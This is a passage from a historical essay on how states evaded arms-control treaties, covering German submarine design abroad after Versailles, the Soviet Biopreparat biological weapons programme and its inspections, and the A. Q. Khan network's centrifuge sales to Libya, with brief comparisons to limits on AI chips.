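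Hitler's government then removed most of the supervision. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret history by a captain who had run the navy's budget department until 1934, records that the commission no longer had a say in secret spending after 1933. The special budget grew greatly, and the navy kept up the concealment until March 1935.

### The Finnish boat and the launch of U-1

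The German navy wanted large submarines of 700 to 900 tons and small ones of about 250 tons, but it had no experience with the small size. In October 1930 a submarine that IvS had designed for Finland successfully completed its trials at the Crichton-Vulcan yard in Turku. The Germans liked the yard's work, found 1.5 million marks, and on 9 October signed a contract for a 250-ton boat.

This time the host state knew about the project. Under an agreement of March 1931, the Finnish defence ministry supervised construction and trials, and Finland could buy the boat at any time until the end of 1937. Until the sale, the boat belonged to no navy and went by its yard number, CV-707. The yard laid the keel in August 1931, worked slowly because the type was new, and launched the boat on 10 May 1933. German crews tested it that summer while a Finnish naval engineer observed. The tests went so well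 that the German navy adopted CV-707 as the prototype for its Type IIA. After another summer of German trials, Finland bought the boat in January 1936 for 19.4 million Finnish marks and named it *Vesikko*.

The prototype took 31 months from contract to launch. The navy ordered U-1, the first of the six Type IIA boats that Deutsche Werke built in Kiel, on 2 February 1935 and commissioned it only four months later, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Britain agreed that June that Germany could have submarines again, so U-1 was nearly finished before it became legal.

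The preparations had taken much longer than four months. Deutsche Werke had set up a design office for the Type II at the start of 1934, and the navy had secretly collected components in Kiel before it gave the order. IvS engineers were also coming home in growing numbers to staff the German yards. The navy had opened a submarine school in 1933, supposedly to teach defence against submarines, and IGEWIT had organised secret training in Finland. Bartenbach returned from Finland in the autumn of 1934 to lead the new submarine organisation. The Finnish boat saved the two and a half years of building and testing a first example. If German designers had begun only in March 1935, when Hitler renounced the treaty's military limits, they would probably not have had a tested small submarine before 1938.

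The Dutch company was no longer much use by then. A report in the *New York Times* on its close ties to the German navy had caused a stir and damaged its business. On 12 December 1934 the navy decided to hand its shares to the shipyards and set 16 March 1935 as the official end of the relationship. From that day on, all design work for German submarines was to be done in Germany.

### Krupp's guns in Sweden

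Krupp did much the same with artillery. In the early 1920s it gave the Swedish arms company Bofors patents and manufacturing rights in return for shares, and eventually owned about a third of the firm. Krupp engineers worked on new guns there, where the restrictions on Germany did not apply. Historians often credit the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, one of the best-known German weapons of the Second World War, to a team that had been at Bofors. Krupp sold its shares in the mid-1930s, when Sweden was restricting foreign ownership of arms makers and Krupp could again design guns openly in Germany.

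### What a count of submarines could not show

A German witness at Nuremberg testified that the navy had always tried to keep to the word of the treaty, in testimony that PHDN also reproduces. The witness said that submarines were developed "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland", and that pilots were not in the navy while they trained because they learned to fly in the year before they joined.

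This is a weak legal defence, because IvS spent its first three years in Kiel, and from 1927 a department of Mentor Bilanz was designing a minelaying submarine in central Berlin. But the witness was right about a good deal. A Dutch company could lawfully design submarines for Turkey, and a Finnish yard could lawfully build one that Finland might buy. German engineers could take jobs in The Hague. The treaty prohibited Germans from giving military instruction abroad, but drawing a pressure hull for a private firm is hard to describe as instruction. An inspector counting submarines in Germany in any year from 1922 to 1934 would have correctly found none.

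The evidence of a violation was in IvS's ownership and funding. The German navy's 28% share made the company part of German rearmament, but it was listed under the name of a firm of auditors. To find it, an inspector would have needed the right to ask who was behind a foreign company, and a reason to ask. The Dutch officials who turned down the first application had a reason to ask, but they were checking the managers' nationality, which was easy to change.

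A limit on AI chips has a similar gap. A researcher who knows how to train a model with less computing can take that knowledge to another country, and counting chips will not reveal the move. This is one reason to take seriously the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues when it bans some research into better algorithms, even though the ban is its most contested part and would be far harder to check than a limit on hardware.

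Having designs and designers did not give Germany many submarines, however. *Maritime Geschichtspolitik als Enttäuschungsverarbeitung*, a chapter on how the German navy dealt with its defeat, describes the navy's secret rearmament as not very successful overall, which is fair if success is measured by the number of boats. Germany entered the war in 1939 with 57 submarines. That November, the navy's submarine staff calculated that the shipyards could not deliver the 35 training boats the navy needed by the following June. The staff proposed buying two from Estonia, which had ordered them from Vickers-Armstrongs after turning IvS down. Estonia did not want to sell, and Germany gave up in July 1940.

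## The Soviet biological weapons programme inside civilian industry

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme on its own territory, unlike the German army and navy, which took their forbidden work abroad. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology agency that also did real pharmaceutical work. From 1975 to 1992 the programme violated a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped to write. Western intelligence services suspected it for most of that time, but they badly underestimated its size until the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

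### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. Britain proposed it in 1969, and the United States gave up its biological weapons programme that November. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. A state that suspected a breach could ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

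Inspectors would have struggled anyway, because the convention defines forbidden material by its purpose. A state may keep dangerous bacteria to make a vaccine or to test protective equipment. The treaty's members later set up an expert group whose mandate, published by the United Nations, was to find verification measures that could show whether a state held agents "of types and in quantities" with no peaceful justification. That requires judging intentions, and the laboratories and fermenters look much the same either way. Material accountancy is little help because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

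### Why Moscow expanded as it signed

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision mainly to two men.

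The first was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and the armed forces were the most likely source. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential advocate. The second was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side and had to answer officers who thought biological weapons pointless in a nuclear age. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the defence ministry, so hardly anyone outside it could object.

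A secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, though the agency seems to have started work only in 1973. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The weapons programme could therefore grow alongside a real civilian one that used the same skills and equipment.

American intelligence may have strengthened the Soviet case for expanding the programme. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971, and it was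 over by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg's view of the damage seems to have changed. In a 2012 history of the programme, he and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later he told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and weapons scientists, and had found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers. The interviews are stronger evidence than the papers, which date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision was taken in 1971. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov also had enough reasons of their own to support the programme.

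Many people in the programme nevertheless believed that the Americans were cheating, or at least heard it often. Former scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all had to attend KGB briefings claiming that the United States had a secret programme. In August 1972 the United States tried openness by showing four Soviet officials round former weapons laboratories that it was converting to cancer research, but the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials later alleged that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and seeing the former laboratories could not have reassured anyone who suspected this.

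### How Biopreparat hid the work

The 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the military side of the programme. Its institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk did their own research, and the armed forces held the stockpile. Biopreparat did research and development for the military from inside the civilian economy. Accounts differ on whether Biopreparat came under the health ministry or the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but the defence ministry was its only customer for weapons work and supplied many of its staff. The agriculture ministry ran a parallel programme against crops and livestock, and a state commission for military industry oversaw all of it.

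Leitenberg described the programme's cover stories, which insiders called legends, in slides for the University of Maryland (2013). Each Biopreparat institute had an open legend for its neighbours, that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Staff heard a closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only people with an "F clearance" officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, later known as Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

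The closed legend was the cleverer of the two cover stories because it accounted for nearly everything a technician might see. The convention allows defensive research, which needs dangerous organisms and high-security laboratories. But the story may not have convinced many people. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only someone with milk still on their lips could have failed to understand what the work was for.

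The programme also took more conventional precautions. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, party documents called biological weapons "Special Problems", and each institute had two KGB departments to handle security and records. Scientists in the military institutes knew about the convention, but their superiors told them the Americans were ignoring it. Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about it. When the convention took effect, *Pravda* reported this without printing the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy their stocks.

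The programme also kept production capacity in reserve. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants that could have started making weapons agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war and gave the order. This part of the programme was especially hard to detect because the plants held no weapons in peacetime. An inspector would have had to notice that a factory was larger or better protected than its products required.

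### Why the estimates differ

*Russia Biological Overview*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people. Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000, including some 9,000 key scientists and engineers. The defence ministry had about 15,000 and the agriculture ministry about 10,000. These figures cover all employees, many of whom did civilian work or did not know what their work was for. Counting only people with full clearance would give a tiny fraction of the total; at Koltsovo the share was under 1%.

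The number of sites is also uncertain. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across all the ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. NTI lists about 38 facilities in Biopreparat alone, but says that some of them did no weapons work and that the defence ministry had at least a dozen installations. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count sites such as vaccine factories with wartime production plans, and Russia has never published a full account that would settle the question.

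### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. When reports reached the Western press early in 1980, the Soviet government blamed infected meat. This was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city, and the Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente.

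The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson repeatedly asked Moscow to let independent scientists visit Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak had occurred in 1979. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and presented 96 cases, attributing them all to diseased animals or their meat. Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

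The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources, including a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, interviews with relatives, gravestones, and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been in the first week of April. Sixty had worked or lived in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. The six villages where animals had died lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

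Five victims from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes beside Compound 19 that started on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility on 2 April. Meselson called the result "definitive proof" (Los Angeles Times (1994)).

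The study proved that the anthrax came from the facility, not from contaminated meat, but it could not determine what the facility had been doing. Officials there said they had been working on a better vaccine, which the convention allows and which would also have required anthrax. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told a newspaper in May 1992, when he was Russian president, that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause".

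In the 1980s the West had much less evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from 1986, correctly accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme in breach of the convention. It also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, a charge that Leitenberg's slides reject. Readers who doubted the second accusation had some reason to doubt the first.

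### Pasechnik's defection and the Kremlin's denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in every later visit to Soviet and Russian sites, thinks the defection was decisive. He writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States already had an impressive body of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that it took Pasechnik to get their leaders' attention. Like the German leakers of the 1920s, he was an insider. Only someone who had worked in the buildings could say what they were for, which satellite images could not show.

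In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the journalist David Hoffman (2010) reports from Kremlin papers he obtained that officials decided in December 1989 to keep up the meat story. In January the foreign ministry suggested that they might exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet statement, and the foreign ministry backed down within a day.

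On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective and partly false letter about the programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, brought the foreign ministry the written reply to the protest. Deputy minister Viktor Karpov told Alibekov he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

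On 17 May 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the biological weapons programme. Shevardnadze said he didn't think its claims could be true but would check. The talking points for his reply in August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." British and American leaders and diplomats raised the subject as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. They held back because they wanted to settle the matter quietly and did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was losing control of the country.

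From November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpile and the machines for filling weapons, because a treaty on chemical weapons was likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet facilities. The military and Biopreparat won repeated delays, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989. The leadership planned to keep the research and the reserve plants, which would have been much easier to explain to inspectors than filled bombs.

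### What the visitors saw in 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let a British and American team visit Biopreparat, and in January 1991 the team went to four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. The two sides had spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the limits of each site and the recording rules. Kelly writes that this gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare their cover stories.

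At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the team saw test chambers that their hosts said were for agricultural projects, and enclosed milling machines that were supposedly for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents properly, and they argued with their hosts over whether they could take samples.

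The team left more suspicious than it had arrived, but it had found nothing that could only have been part of a weapon. Each piece of equipment had some civilian use, and the hosts offered one, however unlikely. These explanations were not credible given the combination of equipment, secrecy and Pasechnik's testimony. That combination persuaded the British and American governments, but their case depended heavily on the word of Pasechnik, a defector.

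Moscow demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had belonged to the old weapons programme. The team saw derelict filling lines, old storage bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers, and claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability. Alibekov had taken part in both sets of visits for the Soviet side. He defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992, where he became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the British and American visitors. He knew more about Biopreparat as a whole than Pasechnik did, though not all his later claims have held up. He publicly described a Soviet biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, which he had not mentioned in his debriefings, and Leitenberg found no evidence that it existed.

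### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral statement

In early 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and in April he banned it by decree. He promised to dismiss the officials who had led it. According to Leitenberg, he never did, and he had put one of them in charge of the disarmament commission. Russia's declaration to the other members of the convention that year left out Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the work on genetic engineering.

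Another defector then reported that forbidden work was continuing. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in which Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, in principle on 24 hours' notice. Leitenberg reads the statement as also committing Russia to open its military facilities. As a first result, Russia held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute that November. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

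The teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At the first three they found large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and stricter containment than the current work needed. Kelly considers this evidence of weapons activity after 1975, but not a "smoking gun". Some sites had already switched to civilian products because they needed the money. The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the past, but they could not establish whether Russia had ended the programme.

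### Why the inspections stalled

The rules helped the hosts because the British and Americans could visit only four sites in each round, and the parties defined a site by its legal boundaries. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the same locations, but the teams could enter them only by giving up visits elsewhere. Russian negotiators later insisted on settling detailed "Rules of the Road" before any military visit, including a limit of two days per site. They also asked for access to American military medical laboratories in other countries.

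Reciprocal inspections also caused trouble in the West. When Russian inspectors asked to see two Pfizer plants in the United States in February 1994, the company was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. According to Kelly, the experience alarmed the American drug industry and contributed to Washington's rejection of a verification protocol for the convention in July 2001. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how negotiations on the protocol collapsed that August after six years. Weeks later the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had built a mock germ factory and a model of a Soviet-designed anthrax bomblet, which it had not declared. The Pentagon said the work was defensive, but some experts thought it broke the convention.

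Leitenberg blames Russian officials for the failure of the trilateral process. He argues that the armed forces and the military-industry commission overruled whatever Russian diplomats conceded, and that Yeltsin lost interest. Kelly also holds Russia mainly responsible, but adds that London and Washington had other business with Moscow that was easier to settle, and neglected the matter. The last document in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which nobody answered.

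The most serious gap was that Russia never gave a complete account of the programme. Without a complete declaration to check, the teams had to compare each site with intelligence. This worked only for Biopreparat, because defectors had come from there. Kelly regards Biopreparat as peripheral, a source of expertise and respectability for the military institutes at the centre of the programme.

### The military institutes

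No foreign inspector ever entered those institutes. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the three main ones, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), were still closed, and that outsiders could not know whether they were continuing offensive work. NTI adds a fourth, in St Petersburg, though Leitenberg thinks it probably did only defensive research. Officers who had led the Soviet programme went on to run Russia's biological defence. The American senator Richard Lugar, who had co-sponsored the programme that paid for much of the clean-up, travelled to Kirov but was turned away at the last minute.

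Zilinskas warned in 2016 that Russia might start a new programme, citing the closed institutes and Vladimir Putin's 2012 call for weapons based on "genetic" principles. These are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show what the laboratories are doing. The purpose of the old programme is also unclear. Its aircraft could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets were in Europe or China, but no known document confirms this.

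## The Khan network and Libya's centrifuges

Libya had too little industry to hide a weapons programme inside it, as the Soviet Union had done. It wanted the material for a nuclear bomb but lacked the factories and trained staff to produce it, so from 1997 to 2003 it bought the equipment from a private network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Khan's suppliers worked in more than a dozen countries, and most of what they sold looked like ordinary industrial goods. American and British intelligence officers discovered the trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, learned of Libya's part in it when Libya confessed.

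### Why Libya bought a plant in parts

Libya belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. From July 1980, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA also required Libya to report its uranium imports and the design of any plant that would process uranium. The treaty allowed Libya to own an enrichment plant, but only under inspection. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs.

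Libya first tried to build its own centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium gas. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a foreign expert worked on them with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that worked. Khan had offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984, but a senior official turned him down because the country lacked the people to use it. Libya made a deal with him in 1991 and later decided that it had overpaid. The UN embargo of 1992 blocked most of that deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. In July 1995 Libya decided to try again and went back to Khan's network.

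Libya also sought help more openly, asking the IAEA in 1982 for assistance with producing uranium fluoride, a step toward making the gas that centrifuges use. The agency refused but later gave it a small training project in fluoride chemistry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004).

Buying parts had another advantage. Material accountancy tracks uranium, and centrifuge parts contain none. Libya did break its safeguards agreement by failing to report uranium imports, uranium experiments and a small centrifuge test site. But it could store thousands of centrifuge parts in a warehouse without creating a discrepancy in its uranium accounts.

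### How a buying network became a selling one

In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company that was helping to build an enrichment plant. In 1976 he took Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where he built the plant that produced the uranium for the country's first nuclear test, in 1998. Western governments opposed the project, so he bought equipment discreetly from European engineers and trading firms. Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Khan then began using this network to sell for profit. He had old centrifuges that Pakistan no longer needed, and he knew which firms would make new parts. He had already sold machines to Iran before Libya approached him again.

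Khan's main organiser was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Much of what is publicly known about the network comes from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police, published in their *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Tahir described a group with no fixed hierarchy, in which middlemen from several countries worked for profit. He had good reason to spread the blame, but the IAEA confirmed the main outline of his account from shipping papers and interviews.

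In 1997 the network sent Libya 20 complete centrifuges of an older type and most of the parts for another 200. Two samples of a more advanced model followed in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 of the advanced machines and later doubled the order to 10,000. Each has roughly 100 components, so the network had to find about a million parts. The CIA believed that Khan had charged $100 million for the whole programme, but when its officers mentioned this figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

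### Who made what

The network assigned each workshop a few components, and few of the people involved needed to know what the finished machine was. The table combines the findings of the IAEA and the Malaysian police with documents from *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), published by the American nuclear analyst David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security. Several entries depend on Tahir's account.

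| Work | Country | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium supply | Singapore | A German metal company's subsidiary sold 300 tonnes, which came from Europe and Russia |
| Machining | Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering made 14 types of part, and a nearby firm made rotors for the older model |
| Motor housings | Switzerland | A workshop finished housings and sent them to Turkey |
| Motors and electrical equipment | Turkey | Workshops assembled motors and power supplies from imported parts |
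| Technical advice | Switzerland, Germany, Britain | Engineers and traders who had dealt with Khan for years found suppliers and chose machine tools |
| Piping and support equipment | South Africa | Suppliers prepared equipment that never reached Libya |
| Repackaging | United Arab Emirates | Tahir's contacts in Dubai received goods and sent them on under new descriptions |
| Further production | Libya | A workshop with Spanish and Italian machinery was meant to make more parts |

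The South African work is the hardest to trace. Tahir said a German engineer had tried and failed to get pipes there for the Libyan workshop, although Libya had already paid. The IAEA also found that in "another African country", Libyan engineers had studied a complete set of support equipment for the 10,000 machines. The agency did not name the country, but South Africa is the only African state on its list of 13 places where the network had goods made or shipped.

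The planned workshop, known as Project Machine Shop 1001, would have made Libya less dependent on foreign suppliers. Seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to use one of its machines. Tahir said a British businessman had drawn up the plans, but the man's son denied that either of them had done anything illegal. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarising an earlier study by Albright's institute, the workshop was supposed to make replacements and additional centrifuges once the network had delivered the first 10,000. It might also have had to make any component the network could not get elsewhere.

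Libya never received the rotating parts of the advanced model, which are the hardest to make, and the institute had not identified any workshop that had agreed to make them. Without them, Libya could not have assembled a single new machine from its many thousands of components.

### What the machinists and customs officers were told

Scomi's factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. Its parent company served the oil industry, and in 2001 Tahir offered it what he called an order for oil and gas parts. The order was worth 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million, and covered up to 15% of the components Libya needed. Scomi therefore received only 2% or 3% of what Libya is said to have paid, although that total also covered uranium, complete machines and a bomb design.

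Tahir installed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as a technical consultant at the factory. Tinner's father Friedrich had dealt with Khan for decades, and his brother Marco's company supplied some of the machine tools. Staff told the police that Urs Tinner took back his drawings when each part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file.

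The factory's manager told reporters that the components were "just normal parts", according to the Taipei Times, and a spokeswoman held up a piece of polished metal that she said could be an ashtray. She said the customer had never explained what the parts were for and the company had never asked. Scomi did not check its customers or how they used its products, and relied on a contract clause that protected it if they broke the law. It sought no export permit because nothing about the order seemed unusual.

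Most of the paperwork contained a false statement somewhere along the route. Suppliers shipped to Dubai with false end-user certificates, which state who will use the goods. Scomi's shipping papers accurately stated that it was exporting metal parts to a trading company in Dubai, but someone there relabelled the goods as used machinery and sent them to Libya. At least once, Tinner had a consignment delivered to a different Dubai company from the one on the delivery note.

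Even a well-informed customs officer might not have recognized the parts as centrifuge components. The police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's nuclear regulator, whose specialists could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. American and European officials told reporters that such precise components had few other uses. Both opinions may be honest, because the regulator was judging individual parts from photographs, while the foreign officials already knew about the network.

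### How long the agencies watched

In the 1990s British intelligence had only scattered clues that Khan was selling nuclear technology. By April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, had evidence linking him to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By March 2002 it knew he was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. Britain and the United States did not stop a shipment until October 2003, about three and a half years after the first clear warning.

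During that time Libya received two sample centrifuges and about two tonnes of uranium gas, a tenth of what it had sought. The machinery for the workshop arrived in late 2001, and around the end of that year the network supplied documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon. From December 2002, large quantities of parts for the advanced centrifuges arrived.

In his memoirs, George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, defended the delay in acting against Khan's network. In Tobey (2017), *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, a former American official quotes Tenet's argument that acting on the first evidence would have removed only the top of the network and let it grow back. An early seizure would also have warned Khan that somebody was informing on him. British officials waited for similar reasons, and also wanted to learn about his other customers. By early 2003 they had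 decided that letting Khan continue was too dangerous.

Journalist Douglas Frantz thinks the CIA waited far too long to act. In an interview for WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, he calls its recruitment of sources brilliant but says it was addicted to information and watched for four years while the network kept selling. In *Fallout*, Collins and Frantz call the eventual action too little, too late. NDTV quotes James Lawler, who led the CIA's operation, as saying "We were very slow", but he was referring to how long analysts took to see that Khan was selling as well as buying.

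Waiting turned out to do little harm as far as the hardware was concerned. When IAEA inspectors examined the advanced centrifuge parts in Libya in January 2004, the parts were still in unopened boxes. But the officials who waited did not know that. In 2001 American analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007. Two years earlier they had said 2015. *Case Study: Libya*, a chapter in the 2005 report of an American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, criticises the analysts for treating the purchase of equipment as proof that Libya could use it. Their estimate made waiting look much riskier than it was.

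Waiting did more harm where information was concerned. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive material, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and easy to copy, so removing the documents from Libya could not show who else had copies. Frantz has the better argument on this point. Waiting would also be riskier with AI chips, which are nearly ready to use on arrival, than with parts that a customer cannot assemble.

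The agencies could wait safely only if they had someone inside the network, and it is unclear when they first did. Some reports say that Urs Tinner was working for the CIA by 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with it to 2003. He has said that he falsified some components. Albright's institute doubts that he was doing so in March 2002, because he had a supplier told that month that about a fifth of its aluminium tubes were poor. The complaint is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since a saboteur would also want to look careful.

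### The seizure of the BBC China

In August 2003 Scomi's fourth shipment left Malaysia in five containers. OODA Loop (2004), summarising a press report, says American spy satellites followed it to Dubai, where the network moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The ship was diverted on its way to Libya, with the consent of the German and Italian governments, and docked at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 3 or 4 October. According to Salisbury, officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took those containers to a guarded warehouse.

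Police listed nine kinds of component in the cargo, about 25,400 pieces in all and none of them rotating parts, or around 2.5% of the million parts Libya needed. Press accounts sometimes exaggerated the cargo, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) describes it as 1,000 centrifuges. The seizure was valuable mainly as evidence, because it let Britain and the United States show what they knew without revealing all their sources.

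The officers knew which ship and which containers to look for, but they still missed one container of centrifuge parts. It reached Libya in March 2004, when the Libyans reported it to the IAEA. Tahir told the police that the same ship had carried goods for the Libyan workshop, that nobody stopped them, and that he had sent electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. The IAEA confirmed the missed container, but only Tahir's word supports the other claims.

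### Libya gives up the programme

Libya had begun talks before the seizure. In March 2003, as the Iraq war was starting, Muammar Qadhafi's son Saif and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told the British that they wanted to "clear the air" about weapons of mass destruction. For months Libya would not accept verification. In September Qadhafi told an American envoy that he wanted to "clean the file", but became angry at the mention of inspections.

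On 7 October a British intelligence officer presented the Libyans with evidence from the *BBC China*. They replied that people who knew nothing about the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. Within two weeks they let British and American experts into the country. The Libyans still held back much of the nuclear programme during that visit. They admitted to it during a second visit in December, after the two governments had shown them more evidence. They also handed over the weapon documents. On 19 December 2003 Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

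The American commission called the seizure a critical factor in the decision. Tobey gives several other reasons, including Libya's need for foreign investment in its oil industry and how quickly the United States had overthrown the Taliban. Libya's slow progress towards a weapon may also have mattered. The seizure did not prompt Libya's first approach to Britain, which came six months earlier, but it made a partial confession much harder to sustain.

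British and American teams removed the uranium gas, weapon documents and centrifuge equipment by March 2004. Libya then gave the IAEA more access than its agreements required, but inspectors could not reconstruct the whole programme. Libya's first account left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, and the IAEA learned of them only in 2007, from members of the network. In 2008 the agency concluded that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has no contrary evidence but cannot confirm an account. Libya's chemical weapons declaration was also false, as it omitted several hundred hidden munitions filled with mustard agent that the new government found after Qadhafi's fall in 2011.

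### Who knew

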